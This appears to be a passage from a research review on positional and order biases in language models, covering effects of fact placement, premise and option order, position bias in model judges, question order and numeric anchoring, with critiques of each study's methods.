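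Ebrahimzadeh and Salili distributed ten facts through a prompt of maximum length in nine patterns. Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat did well on all nine. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten facts when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle. Both of these patterns scattered the facts, and they differed in where they put them, so the contrast can't show that scattering causes difficulty independently of position, which is Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's argument.

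The results for Claude-4.5-haiku are better evidence. It answered at most 20 per cent of the reasoning questions correctly when the facts were scattered mostly near the ends of the prompt, where it otherwise did best. When all the facts were in one paragraph, it averaged 48 per cent in prompts of the same length. However, each model took only one quiz per pattern with each version of the prompt, so the result may depend on the particular arrangement.

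In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved an entire school mathematics problem, including its question, from the end of a prompt to the middle. They surrounded it with one of three kinds of filler: other mathematics problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, or ordinary prose. The prompts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long.

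For some models, the drop in accuracy in the middle of the prompt depended heavily on the type of filler. In the longest prompts filled with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 per cent of the problems placed at the end and 8 per cent of those placed in the middle. When the filler was ordinary prose, it did as well in the middle as at the end. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, stayed within 4 points of their end-of-prompt accuracy when the filler was worked solutions. But when the filler was unsolved problems, these three and Xiaomi's newer MiMo-V2.5-Pro all did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length.

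Judging by the errors, one reason may be that the models often solved the wrong problem. Among the five older models, 76 per cent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 per cent at the end. A prompt full of unsolved problems makes it harder to tell which one needs an answer, and the end is a natural place for the real question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't fully separate this interference from an effect of position. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so small differences are uncertain. They never placed the problem at the start, so the experiment could not have found a U shape.

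### Finding an item by its position

In all these experiments, the question describes the content of the relevant text. A user may instead identify text by its position, such as the last paragraph of a report or the second-to-last line of a program. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of request in *The Position Curse*, using lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. Some questions asked for the item at a given position, counted from the beginning, the end or another item. Others named an item and asked for its position.

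Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model from Alibaba, was much less accurate when it had to count from the end of a list. With 20 items, it scored 83.9 per cent on questions that counted from the beginning and 16.1 per cent on questions that counted from the end, where random guessing among the items would score 5 per cent. It made no errors when asked how many items a list contained, so the wrong answers were not simply due to misjudging the list's length.

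Larger commercial models had the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 answered incorrectly 27 per cent of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter in a list of four. Given a two-line program, it usually failed to identify the second-to-last line, which is also the first. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4 did worse counting backwards than forwards in lists of 20 letters.

These failures differ from the dip in the middle. The last items of a list are usually the closest to the question, so a preference for recent text should make them easy to retrieve. The model instead struggles to work out which item the question refers to. Most of the tests required an immediate answer, but some models did considerably better when they could write out intermediate steps. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 63 to 94 per cent, with most of the gain on backward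 questions. The smallest models gained little or got slightly worse.

### Memory tests designed for people

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the digit span test, participants see a series of digits and repeat it in order. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated series of up to 20 without error. The models also had near-perfect scores on the other tasks. The comparison is unequal because only the models could still read the material when they answered.

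Leading models could also repeat digits in reverse order, although they had trouble counting backwards. The tasks differ because a model that writes out a whole list in reverse can use each digit it has just written to find the next one, while a model that must immediately name the third item from the end has no such intermediate step.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to imitate people with limited memory. This made little difference on most tasks, and the models' mistakes were often unlike human ones. In the digit span test, 87 per cent of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55 per cent of people's. The models tended to reproduce the whole series with one or two digits changed in the middle. When the researchers instead made models answer from at most four notes, the models' scores came closer to human scores, but the models often left off the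 end of the series.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, looked directly for the serial position curve. They gave GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models lists of 12 words and asked whether particular words had been in them. All three models recognised every word, whatever its position. Cao and colleagues count this as a difference from people, but the test could hardly have revealed a curve, because scores were perfect and people's curve is flatter for recognition than for recall.

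Making a list harder can weaken a model's recall of the middle. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) tested Mamba, a model that compresses earlier text into a running summary and can't look back at each token. When every fact in a list used the same verb, "likes", Mamba recalled the beginning and end much better than the middle. Varying the verbs improved recall of the middle, although some advantage for the beginning and end remained.

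Cao and colleagues found closer parallels with people in how memories interfere with one another. They gave GPT-4.1 lists of facts, such as who was in which place, and asked it to tell them apart from new combinations of the same people and places. With 32 facts, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 91.5 per cent when each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one. People show a similar decline, which psychologists call the fan effect. GPT-4.1 also accepted 11.4 per cent of words that were closely related to a list but absent from it, compared with 5.3 per cent of other absent words. People make the same kind of error, but the two open models never did.

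Accuracy also fell as the list of facts grew longer. Cao and colleagues treat this as another similarity to people, who recall a smaller share of a longer list. But their test measured recognition, and they note that list length has little or no effect in well-controlled recognition experiments with people, so GPT-4.1 differed from people on that comparison.

In a longer experiment, Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 all the test questions in one continuous context. Accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent in the first block of questions to 67.1 per cent in the last. The model still recognised almost all the pairs it had seen, but the share of false combinations it accepted rose from 12.7 per cent at the start to 64.9 per cent at the end. The pairs were in random order, so their position in the original list could not explain the decline. By the last questions, the context also contained all the earlier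 ones, with the same names in many other combinations.

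## Experiments that reorder evidence, premises and answer options

The order of sentences in a prompt may change a model's answer, even in a prompt of a few hundred words, where the model can usually find every sentence. Researchers have tested this by rearranging the premises of a proof, answer options, conflicting documents, and the questions themselves.

### The order of premises

What follows from a set of premises doesn't depend on their order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested whether models' proofs depend on it all the same. Suppose that Alice is A, and a model has to prove that she is D from three rules:

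| Forward order | Shuffled order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| If A, then B | If C, then D | If C, then D |
| If B, then C | If A, then B | If B, then C |
| If C, then D | If B, then C | If A, then B |

In the forward order, each step of the proof uses the next rule in the list. In the shuffled order, the model has to skip the first rule, use the other two and then go back. The reverse order suits someone who works backward from the question, since D requires C, C requires B, and B requires A, which is given.

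Chen and colleagues used nonsense words instead of letters, and their problems needed 4 to 12 rules. To score an order, they took the share of rule pairs in the same order as in the proof and subtracted the share in the opposite order. The forward order scores 1 and the reverse order scores −1. The shuffled example scores −1/3 because only one of its three pairs is in proof order. Every conclusion was provable, and they accepted only complete, valid proofs. The table gives the percentage they accepted for problems with 12 rules.

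| Model | Forward (1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Reverse (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best with the forward order but differed on the other orders. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from that of the proof. GPT-4-turbo did worst with the order closest to the forward one and fairly well with the reverse order. The two weaker models almost never produced a valid proof except in the forward order.

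The errors suggest that this happened because the models tended to use the rules in the order listed. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they often made up the fact it needed. The share of PaLM 2-L's proofs that failed because of an invented fact rose from 8.5 per cent in the forward order to 30 per cent in reverse.

These failures differ from the loss of facts in the middle of long prompts. Chen and colleagues placed a block of eight relevant rules at the beginning, middle or end of a list that also contained ten irrelevant rules. Wherever the block stood, PaLM 2-L proved 67 or 68 per cent of the conclusions when the relevant rules were in forward order and about 45 per cent when they were shuffled.

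The researchers also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. The problem states only after all this that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The correct answer is 240 bills. One model subtracted the 10 lost bills at the end and answered 290. The other three also failed, although all four had solved the original version.

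Across the whole set, accuracy fell by 7 to 16 points, depending on the model. A typical reordering would probably lower accuracy less, because Chen and colleagues had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, keeping only orders that left the correct answer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also argue that models are much more sensitive to premise order than people are. Their main evidence is an experiment by Girotto and colleagues (1997), in which order didn't affect people's performance on simple inferences of the kind used in the proofs. But that experiment changed whether a fact came before or after a rule, not the order of many rules. Chen and colleagues didn't test people on the problems they gave the models, and a person reading 12 shuffled rules about nonsense words might well make mistakes too.

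All four models predate today's reasoning models. The prompts for the logic problems asked for a step-by-step derivation, so writing out the steps did not remove the effect. But a reasoning model can also go back over a list and discard a failed attempt before it answers, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to its performance.

### Choices between options

Unlike a proof, many choices can't be checked for correctness. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which wall colour was best for a child's room and which job applicant was strongest. The researchers sorted the colours and résumés into four levels of quality, compared only options from the same level, and presented them in every possible order.

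The models tended to choose the first of two options when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which this bias switched direction varied. For colours, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first option only at the highest level, GPT-4o-mini at the top two levels and Llama 3 8B at all but the lowest.

With three options, two of the models sometimes favoured the middle one. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at the second-lowest level, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83 per cent of the time at the lowest. Llama 3 8B, however, never chose the middle colour at the second-highest level, and chose the first and last equally often. Yin and colleagues know of no similar preference for the middle in human choices. They suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard, which could explain why quality matters when there are two options, but they acknowledge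 that this doesn't easily explain the preference for the middle of three.

A model that always picks the first of two colours may have no preference and use position to break the tie, which does no harm. Or it may have a preference too weak to overcome the effect of position, in which case it can choose the colour it prefers less.

Yin and colleagues separated these possibilities with the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into a model's answers. At temperature 0, a model almost always gives its most likely answer. They illustrate the method with a model that values colour *a* at 5 and colour *b* at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first:

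- At temperature 0, *a* wins when it comes first (5.2 against 5.1), and so does *b* (5.3 against 5). Each colour wins half the time, as it would if the model had no preference.
- At a higher temperature, suppose chance adds anything from −0.4 to +0.4 to the value of the first option. Colour *a* now wins 62.5 per cent of the time when it comes first, but *b* wins 87.5 per cent of the time when it does. Over both orders together, *b* wins 62.5 per cent of the time, which reveals the preference.

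In the colour experiment, each model chose between one pair of colours at each of the four quality levels, giving 12 combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98 per cent of the time in all 12. At temperature 1, they showed a statistically significant preference for one of the colours in eight. In the other four, the model may have had no preference or one too weak to detect. The results for résumés were similar, and in one pair the model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other.

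Order can therefore override a preference, at least in these models. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs of colours in which neither option consistently won. The preferences that order overrode may also have been slight, as in the example, where the two colours differ by only 0.1.

Order influenced the hiring decisions more than gender did. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8 per cent of the time, close to the 93.6 per cent for two candidates of the same gender. Claude 3 Haiku also favoured some names, choosing "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64 per cent of 128 comparisons, regardless of résumé or position. Such preferences partly masked the effect of order.

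Order should matter less when a model is confident in its answer. In *Serial Position Effects of Large Language Models*, Guo and Vosoughi (2025) found order effects in a wide range of models, and the effects tended to be smaller where a model was more accurate. They found no clear relationship between the effects and the type of task, and suspect that the task, the model and the prompt all contribute.

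Tamba (2026) argues in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* that an easy test can hide position bias, because a model that gets almost every question right gives few wrong answers for position to influence. Many published measurements compare only two orders of the answer options, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from random variation and differences between questions. Tamba's software instead presents each question with the options in every possible order, which takes 24 versions of a four-option question.

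The order of items in a prompt can also affect longer responses. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe each topic in a list and then rearranged the list. A topic's position affected the structure and coherence of the text, and some models changed the order of the topics or left some out. The size of these effects varied between models and topics.

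### Two documents that disagree

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) measured how much the effect of order depends on a prompt's wording. She gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google, two short documents that recommended different answers, such as the project management methods "Agile" and "Waterfall". The model had to answer with one of the two words.

A model may favour "Waterfall" because the word is more common or fits the sentence better. Suppose this adds 1 to its preference for "Waterfall", and that coming first adds 0.5 to the preference for either word. The model then favours "Waterfall" by 1.5 when that document comes first and by 0.5 when it comes second. The average of these two values, 1, is the effect of the word, and half their difference, 0.5, is the effect of position.

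Some of Fitch's documents also had labels, such as "Official Guideline" and "Team Update". Swapping only the order of the documents would not have separated the effect of the label from the effect of the word, so she used four versions of each prompt, with each word appearing in each position and under each label. In a pilot without this balancing, the model's preference for certain words alone caused a swing of 1.58 nats. Nats are logarithmic, and a preference of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

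Fitch tested 13 pairs of words in ten prompt formats. In every format, the model favoured the first document on average. Moving a document from last to first multiplied the odds of its answer by about 1.4 in the format with the weakest effect and about 5.9 in the format with the strongest. Fitch reports these effects as 0.172 and 0.884 nats, which are half the change in log-odds. For two formats, Fitch could not rule out that the effect was too small to matter.

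The effect was strongest, at 0.884, when the documents had neutral labels, such as "Document A", and were identical except for the recommended word. Replacing the neutral labels with ones that named a source reduced it to 0.569. Keeping the neutral labels but wording the documents differently reduced it to 0.635. This last comparison is less reliable because the result for differently worded documents is averaged over an extra arrangement, which may itself have lowered the figure.

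Fitch also tested whether the effect came from the model copying a repeated phrase, such as "is Agile", from the first document. If so, removing the phrase should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect grew by 0.40 nats with neutral labels and didn't detectably change with labels that named a source.

A developer who measures the benefit of coming first in one prompt can't assume it will be the same in another. Fitch's experiment covers one small model and one subject, so the consistent preference for the first document may not hold elsewhere. Yin and colleagues found that the quality of the options could change whether earlier or later ones were preferred.

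### Models as judges

Developers often have one model judge the output of others, usually by showing it two answers and asking which is better. An early study of this method, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024), found that when ChatGPT was the judge, changing only the order of the answers could let Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions.

Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, examined 15 judge models on 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 judgements in all. They measured three things:

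- Repetition stability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same prompt again.
- Position consistency is how often the same answer wins after the two answers swap places.
- Preference fairness is whether the judge's inconsistent verdicts lean towards one position.

Without the first measure, a judge that answers partly at random could appear to respond to order. An earlier version of the paper, *Judging the Judges* (2024), reported that the bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers and hardly at all on prompt length. If so, order should bias judgments most when the two answers are about equally good.

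Lech Mazur (2026), who publishes tests of language models, noticed that GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first option when he used ChatGPT, so he designed a test using close comparisons. Two models each made the same small edit to a short story, which gave two nearly identical versions. Judge models rated both versions and chose the better one, once in each order. On average, they chose the version shown first 63 per cent of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale.

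The median judge changed its choice in 45 per cent of the pairs for which it named a winner in both orders. GPT-5.4 did so in 66 per cent, the most of any model. Mistral Large 3 was an exception in that it tended to choose the second story. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro changed its choice least often, in 20 per cent of those pairs, but it named a winner in both orders for only 55 per cent of all pairs. Declaring more ties can make a judge look more consistent.

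A judge that picked a story at random would change its choice half the time, so chance could account for much of the median of 45 per cent. *Ingest*, a set of independent notes on the published data, lists 27 judges, 386 prompts and 10,422 answers, or one answer per prompt from each judge. Mazur's test therefore has no equivalent of repetition stability. Chance is much less likely to explain GPT-5.4's 66 per cent, which is well above half, or the average preference for the first story.

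The stories were also so similar that many judges may have had no real preference, as in the tie-breaking that Yin and colleagues describe. The rates could be much lower for answers that clearly differ in quality. Mazur suggests that order biases people less than it biases the models, and cites research on the order of answers in surveys. But no people judged these stories, and choosing an answer in a survey is a different task.

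### When the judgement takes place

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that the order of evidence affects people differently depending on whether they judge after each item or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether timing has a similar effect on language models. Timing did affect which position had more influence, but across many models the biases were the opposite of those found in people. They were also stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

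Guo and Vosoughi found that more accurate models show smaller effects. This need not conflict with the result for newer models, because a model can become more accurate on questions with known answers and still weigh evidence unevenly when it has to form a judgement. Higher accuracy on such questions is therefore little reason to expect a model to weigh evidence more evenly.

A model that gives an estimate after each piece of evidence in the same conversation also reads its own earlier estimates. A difference between the two timings could therefore come from the order of the evidence, from those estimates or from both.

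Models may also give too much weight to the latest result when they learn from experience. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), people and models from the GPT and Gemini families chose repeatedly between options and saw the outcome each time. In tasks without rare outcomes, the models' choices closely followed the result of the previous round but not the results before it. In one such task, the models chose the better option only 50 to 55 per cent of the time two rounds after it had paid more, so that earlier result seemed to have little effect. People's choices reflected results from more rounds.

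### The order of the questions

Even when the evidence stays in place, changing the order of the questions can change the answers. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about a man and a woman who work at a hospital. One is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models had to estimate three kinds of probability:

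- The prior is the chance that the man or the woman is the doctor before any further information.
- The posterior is the same chance after learning that one of them recently performed surgery.
- The likelihoods are the percentages of doctors and of nurses who perform surgery.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior from the prior and the likelihoods. The likelihoods were requested first in half of the conversations and last in the other half.

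The order had a large effect on the models' posteriors. Vitali and Banaji measured it on a scale from 0, where the order makes no difference, to 1, where every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other. The effect was 0.74 for Claude, 0.54 for GPT-4o, and 0.33 for 294 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment.

In a second experiment, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order again changed the models' answers but not those of 348 people. This experiment is therefore the only evidence that the order affects models but not people.

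Claude's answers in the hospital experiment suggest how the effect may arise. Both models almost always put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero. If no nurse performs surgery, the doctor must have performed it, so the posterior must be 100 per cent. Claude gave that posterior in all 210 conversations where it had to state the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95 per cent when it had to give the posterior first.

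Asking for the likelihoods first thus made Claude more consistent with its own figures. In that order, the zero it had given was already in the context when it estimated the posterior, and it may have followed that number. But the question about likelihoods could also have drawn Claude's attention to how rarely nurses operate, whatever number it gave. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the user supply the percentages in some conversations and the model produce the same percentages in others.

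## Experiments that add an outside number to an estimation question

In the hospital problem, Claude itself produced the number that may have steered it. Most anchoring experiments instead put the number in the user's message, using one of two designs from human research. In the two-step design, the user first asks whether the true value is higher or lower than some number, as in the question about Norway's fjords. In the incidental design, the prompt only mentions an unrelated number, such as the slot machine's 114, before the question.

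A shift in the answer is easier to call a mistake when the number is incidental to the question. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may have chosen that figure for a reason, so a model that treats it as a hint isn't necessarily wrong. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem by using a wheel of fortune, which made the number appear to come from chance.

Some early experiments on models used numbers that deserved more weight than one spun on a wheel. According to Huang and colleagues, Lou and Sun (2024) worded their hints as facts or expert opinions. A model that moves towards an expert's figure may be using it as evidence. That justification is weaker when the prompt tells the model to ignore the hint, and Jhang notes that the stronger GPT models in Lou and Sun's study kept following hints despite that instruction.

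### How often models follow the number

Huang and colleagues applied both designs to 11 models, using a question set called SynAnchors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated candidate questions from a few examples, and people selected those whose answers common models were unlikely to have learned. The final set has 60 two-step questions and 40 incidental ones. Most models answered each two-step question 100 times after a high anchor and 100 times after a low one. They answered each incidental question 100 times with the number and 100 times without it.

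They counted a two-step question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed by a statistically significant amount and the anchoring index was above 0.4, the bottom of the usual human range. For incidental questions, the change in answers had to be statistically significant and average more than 20 per cent. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Two-step: average index | Two-step: questions anchored | Incidental: average relative error | Incidental: questions anchored | All questions anchored |
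|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 0.62 | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 0.23 | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 0.23 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 0.16 | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 0.11 | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 0.11 | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 0.08 | 5.0% | 22.0% |

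Every model followed the outside number on some questions. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, followed it on 60.5 per cent of the questions. Larger models followed it less often, and the two reasoning models least often.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. With 100 answers per anchor, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the classification of many questions depends on the index cut-off of 0.4. A question with an index of 0.39 counts as unaffected, although its anchors moved the answer by more than a third of the distance between them.

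The two designs also have very different cut-offs. If a model puts a pelican's weight at 10 kilograms without the slot machine and at 12 with it, the answer has changed by 20 per cent but has moved only 2 of the 104 units towards the machine's 114, a pull of about 0.02. An answer can therefore count as anchored in the incidental design with far less pull than the two-step design requires. Most models still had fewer anchored questions in the incidental design, which suggests that unrelated numbers affect them much less than two-step anchors do.

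The choice of questions probably raises all the figures, because Huang and colleagues selected questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. Jhang later screened the 60 two-step questions for another experiment and rejected 24. Nineteen of those had no factual answer because they asked about matters such as preferences, bargaining or pay. Three others had ambiguous units or quantities, and two had questionable answers. When a question asks about a fair salary, a figure from the user may be the best information a model has.

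### Confidence and accuracy

In Bose's experiment, an anchor had no effect on quantities that the model had learned and a very large effect on invented ones. A model's answer about something it has learned is usually both correct and confident, so that result can't show whether correctness or confidence protects against the anchor. Owusu and Feldman (2026) separated the two in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*. They took 50 general-knowledge questions, with high and low anchors, from a collection of experiments on people. Before each question, they put a sentence about a slot machine. In one example, the machine stops on 64 or 79, and the question is how old Gandhi was when he died.

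Owusu and Feldman listed nine possible answers to each question and calculated how the model divided its probability among them with no anchor, with the low anchor and with the high anchor. They measured confidence as the highest probability that any answer had without an anchor, and influence as the share of the probability that moved between answers when an anchor was added. If three answers have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent without the anchor and 50, 30 and 20 per cent with it, the influence is 0.10.

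Owusu and Feldman tested six small models from the Llama and Qwen families. The anchor's influence was about 0.04 lower for each standard deviation increase in a model's confidence. When they controlled for confidence, accuracy made no detectable difference, so the anchor influenced a confidently wrong model about as much as one that was right. The main results held when they extended the test to 99 questions.

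Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern. Suppose an anchor multiplies the odds of a rival answer by 2.7. If the model starts with 50 per cent on each of two answers, the rival rises to 73 per cent, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the rival starts at 5 per cent, it rises to about 12.5 per cent, a gain of less than 8 points. The anchor multiplies the odds by the same amount in both cases, so the smaller change in a confident model's answers doesn't show that it processes the anchor differently. Low confidence would still be a useful warning sign, since a developer could check uncertain estimates more carefully.

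The link between confidence and resistance was stronger in the models trained to follow instructions or trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. In the two base models, which were trained only to continue text, the combined analysis found almost no link. Owusu and Feldman suggest that a link exists within each base model but disappears in the combined analysis because the two models' confidence scores aren't comparable. Their evidence comes from separate regressions that also estimate a baseline for each question. Since a model has only one confidence score per question, these regressions can't separate the effect of confidence from the question's baseline, so the explanation remains unproven.

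High anchors had more influence than low ones. In the instruction-trained models, high anchors moved the average estimate towards themselves on 78 to 86 per cent of questions. Low anchors did so on only 50 to 64 per cent, at or slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The measure of influence ignores direction, so some of the influence it records for low anchors in these models is a disturbance of the estimate rather than a pull towards the anchor.

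### Where the number appears

The slot machine sentence always came first in that experiment. The preprint *Bias by Necessity* gives the most direct evidence on placement, because it moves an anchor through an eight-sentence context. It tested 12 models from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, each on 200 trials based on 20 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. Anchors near the beginning shifted the estimates most, and the average shift shrank as the anchor moved towards the end. A curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off accounted for 89 per cent of the variation, compared with 74 per cent for a straight line.

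The researchers argue that causal attention inevitably gives early text an advantage, and they expected a similar advantage in people, who also take in information in sequence. To test this, they asked 289 people for eight estimates, such as the length of the Nile. The question always came last, and some people saw the anchor before the background information while others saw it after. All the anchors were clearly too high or too low.

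Each answer's score was its distance from the anchor divided by the distance between the anchor and the true value. Unlike the usual anchoring index, this score falls as anchoring gets stronger. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came before the background and 0.68 when it came after. If the true value is 100 and the anchor is 200, these scores correspond to estimates of 149 and 132. People therefore stayed closer to the anchor when they saw it before the background, even though an anchor placed after it was nearer to the question and probably fresher in their minds.

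Selective accessibility is one possible explanation. A person who already has a number in mind may pay more attention to background facts that fit it, and an anchor shown after the background can't affect how the person reads those facts. The experiment doesn't test this explanation against the preprint's.

The preprint reports an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.68, but its other figures imply a larger effect. The two averages differ by 0.17, and the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.23, which gives an effect of about 0.79. The reported t value of 6.42 implies about 0.76 for a sample of this size. The researchers had predicted an effect between 0.35 and 0.55. The reported effect is within that range, but the effects implied by the averages and the t value are well above it.

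Even a correct match would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because most of the predicted size came from existing research on people. To make the prediction, the researchers calculated an asymmetry of about 0.05 from the models' results and multiplied it by a scaling constant from research on human anchoring. The constant has to lie between about 7 and 11 to produce the predicted range.

In a second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a two-digit or six-digit number. The position of the anchor mattered more with six digits. The preprint also reports that position mattered less to people with a larger working memory, with a correlation of −0.38. But each participant saw anchors in only one position, so the experiment could not measure an individual's position effect to correlate with memory. The comparison between groups is easier to interpret. The position effect was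 0.61 standard deviations in the third of participants with the lowest memory scores and 0.24 in the third with the highest.

Both the models and the people in these experiments gave more weight to early anchors. The similarity is in behaviour, for one arrangement of eight sentences given to models and one short background passage given to people. A model can access the whole context when it answers, so giving people a second task, such as remembering digits, has no clear equivalent for models.

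### Random numbers and reference sources

Jhang describes *AnchorBench* (Borjigin and colleagues, 2026) as a test that separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and presents them in several ways. Jhang's own experiment presents the same number either as a random output or as a figure from a reliable reference source.

The main part of the experiment has 50 questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new ones, with anchors a factor of 1.5 above and below the true value. Jhang defines source selectivity as the anchoring index for the reference figures minus the index for the random numbers.

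Suppose the true value is 60, so the anchors are 40 and 90. A model estimates 50 and 72 when the anchors are presented as reference figures, and 58 and 62 when they are presented as random numbers. On the logarithmic scale, the index is 0.45 for the reference figures and 0.08 for the random numbers, so source selectivity is 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37.

Selectivity may be near zero because a model can answer the question unaided and ignores both sources, or because it is swayed by any number and follows both. Telling these cases apart requires both indices as well as their difference. Qwen3-8B, a small model run with its reasoning switched off, had an index of about 0.95 for random numbers. It followed them almost completely, so it could hardly follow a reference much more.

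The larger models behaved very differently. The average index for random numbers was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, which fits Bose's finding that anchors did not affect the same model's estimates of real quantities. The index was also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang's planned significance tests found no reliable pull from the random numbers in gpt-oss-120b or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang had downgraded the tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and the two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash because these models could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

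Jhang found that the models didn't respond uniformly to the change of source. The wording may also affect the results. Jhang describes the random version as including a "higher or lower" question but doesn't mention one when describing the reference version. If only the random version made the model compare the quantity with the anchor, selectivity would reflect that extra step as well as the source. The extra step could strengthen the pull of the random number and make a model look less selective than it is.

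This experiment shares 30 questions with SynAnchors, but it uses newer models, anchors closer to the truth, and a prompt that identifies the irrelevant number as random. Any of these differences could explain why the larger models were harder to anchor, so the results don't contradict those from SynAnchors.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

In SynAnchors, the two reasoning models were anchored on the fewest questions. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports anchoring in simulated price negotiations where the model playing the seller was told to use an anchor. According to Jhang's summary, reasoning models were less susceptible there too. These comparisons suggest that a model may correct itself if it can reason before answering. But reasoning models usually also differ from the others in size, age and training.

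In SynAnchors, the reasoning models also had only a small advantage over the best conventional model, GPT-4o. Of the 60 two-step questions, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19, Qwen3 on 20 and GPT-4o on 22. The gap between these three models and the small models was much larger, but it may have little to do with reasoning.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) varied the amount of reasoning directly. It tested seven models from four companies on 30 short management scenarios from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), five for each of six biases. Each anchoring scenario has two versions. The control version asks for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale, and the anchored version first tells the model to compare the quantity with a given number.

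For each scenario, the bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. If the average moves from the fifth option to the seventh on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A positive score means the answer moved in the direction people's answers usually move.

Kraishan limited the reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens they used. The averages show that the limit is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model does.

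| Model | Limit of 0 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens under three different reasoning limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept reasoning even with a limit of zero and often exceeded the limit of 1,024 tokens. Kraishan therefore compared the bias scores with the tokens each model had used. Comparing them only with the limits could have suggested that eight times as much reasoning made no difference, when the amount had barely changed.

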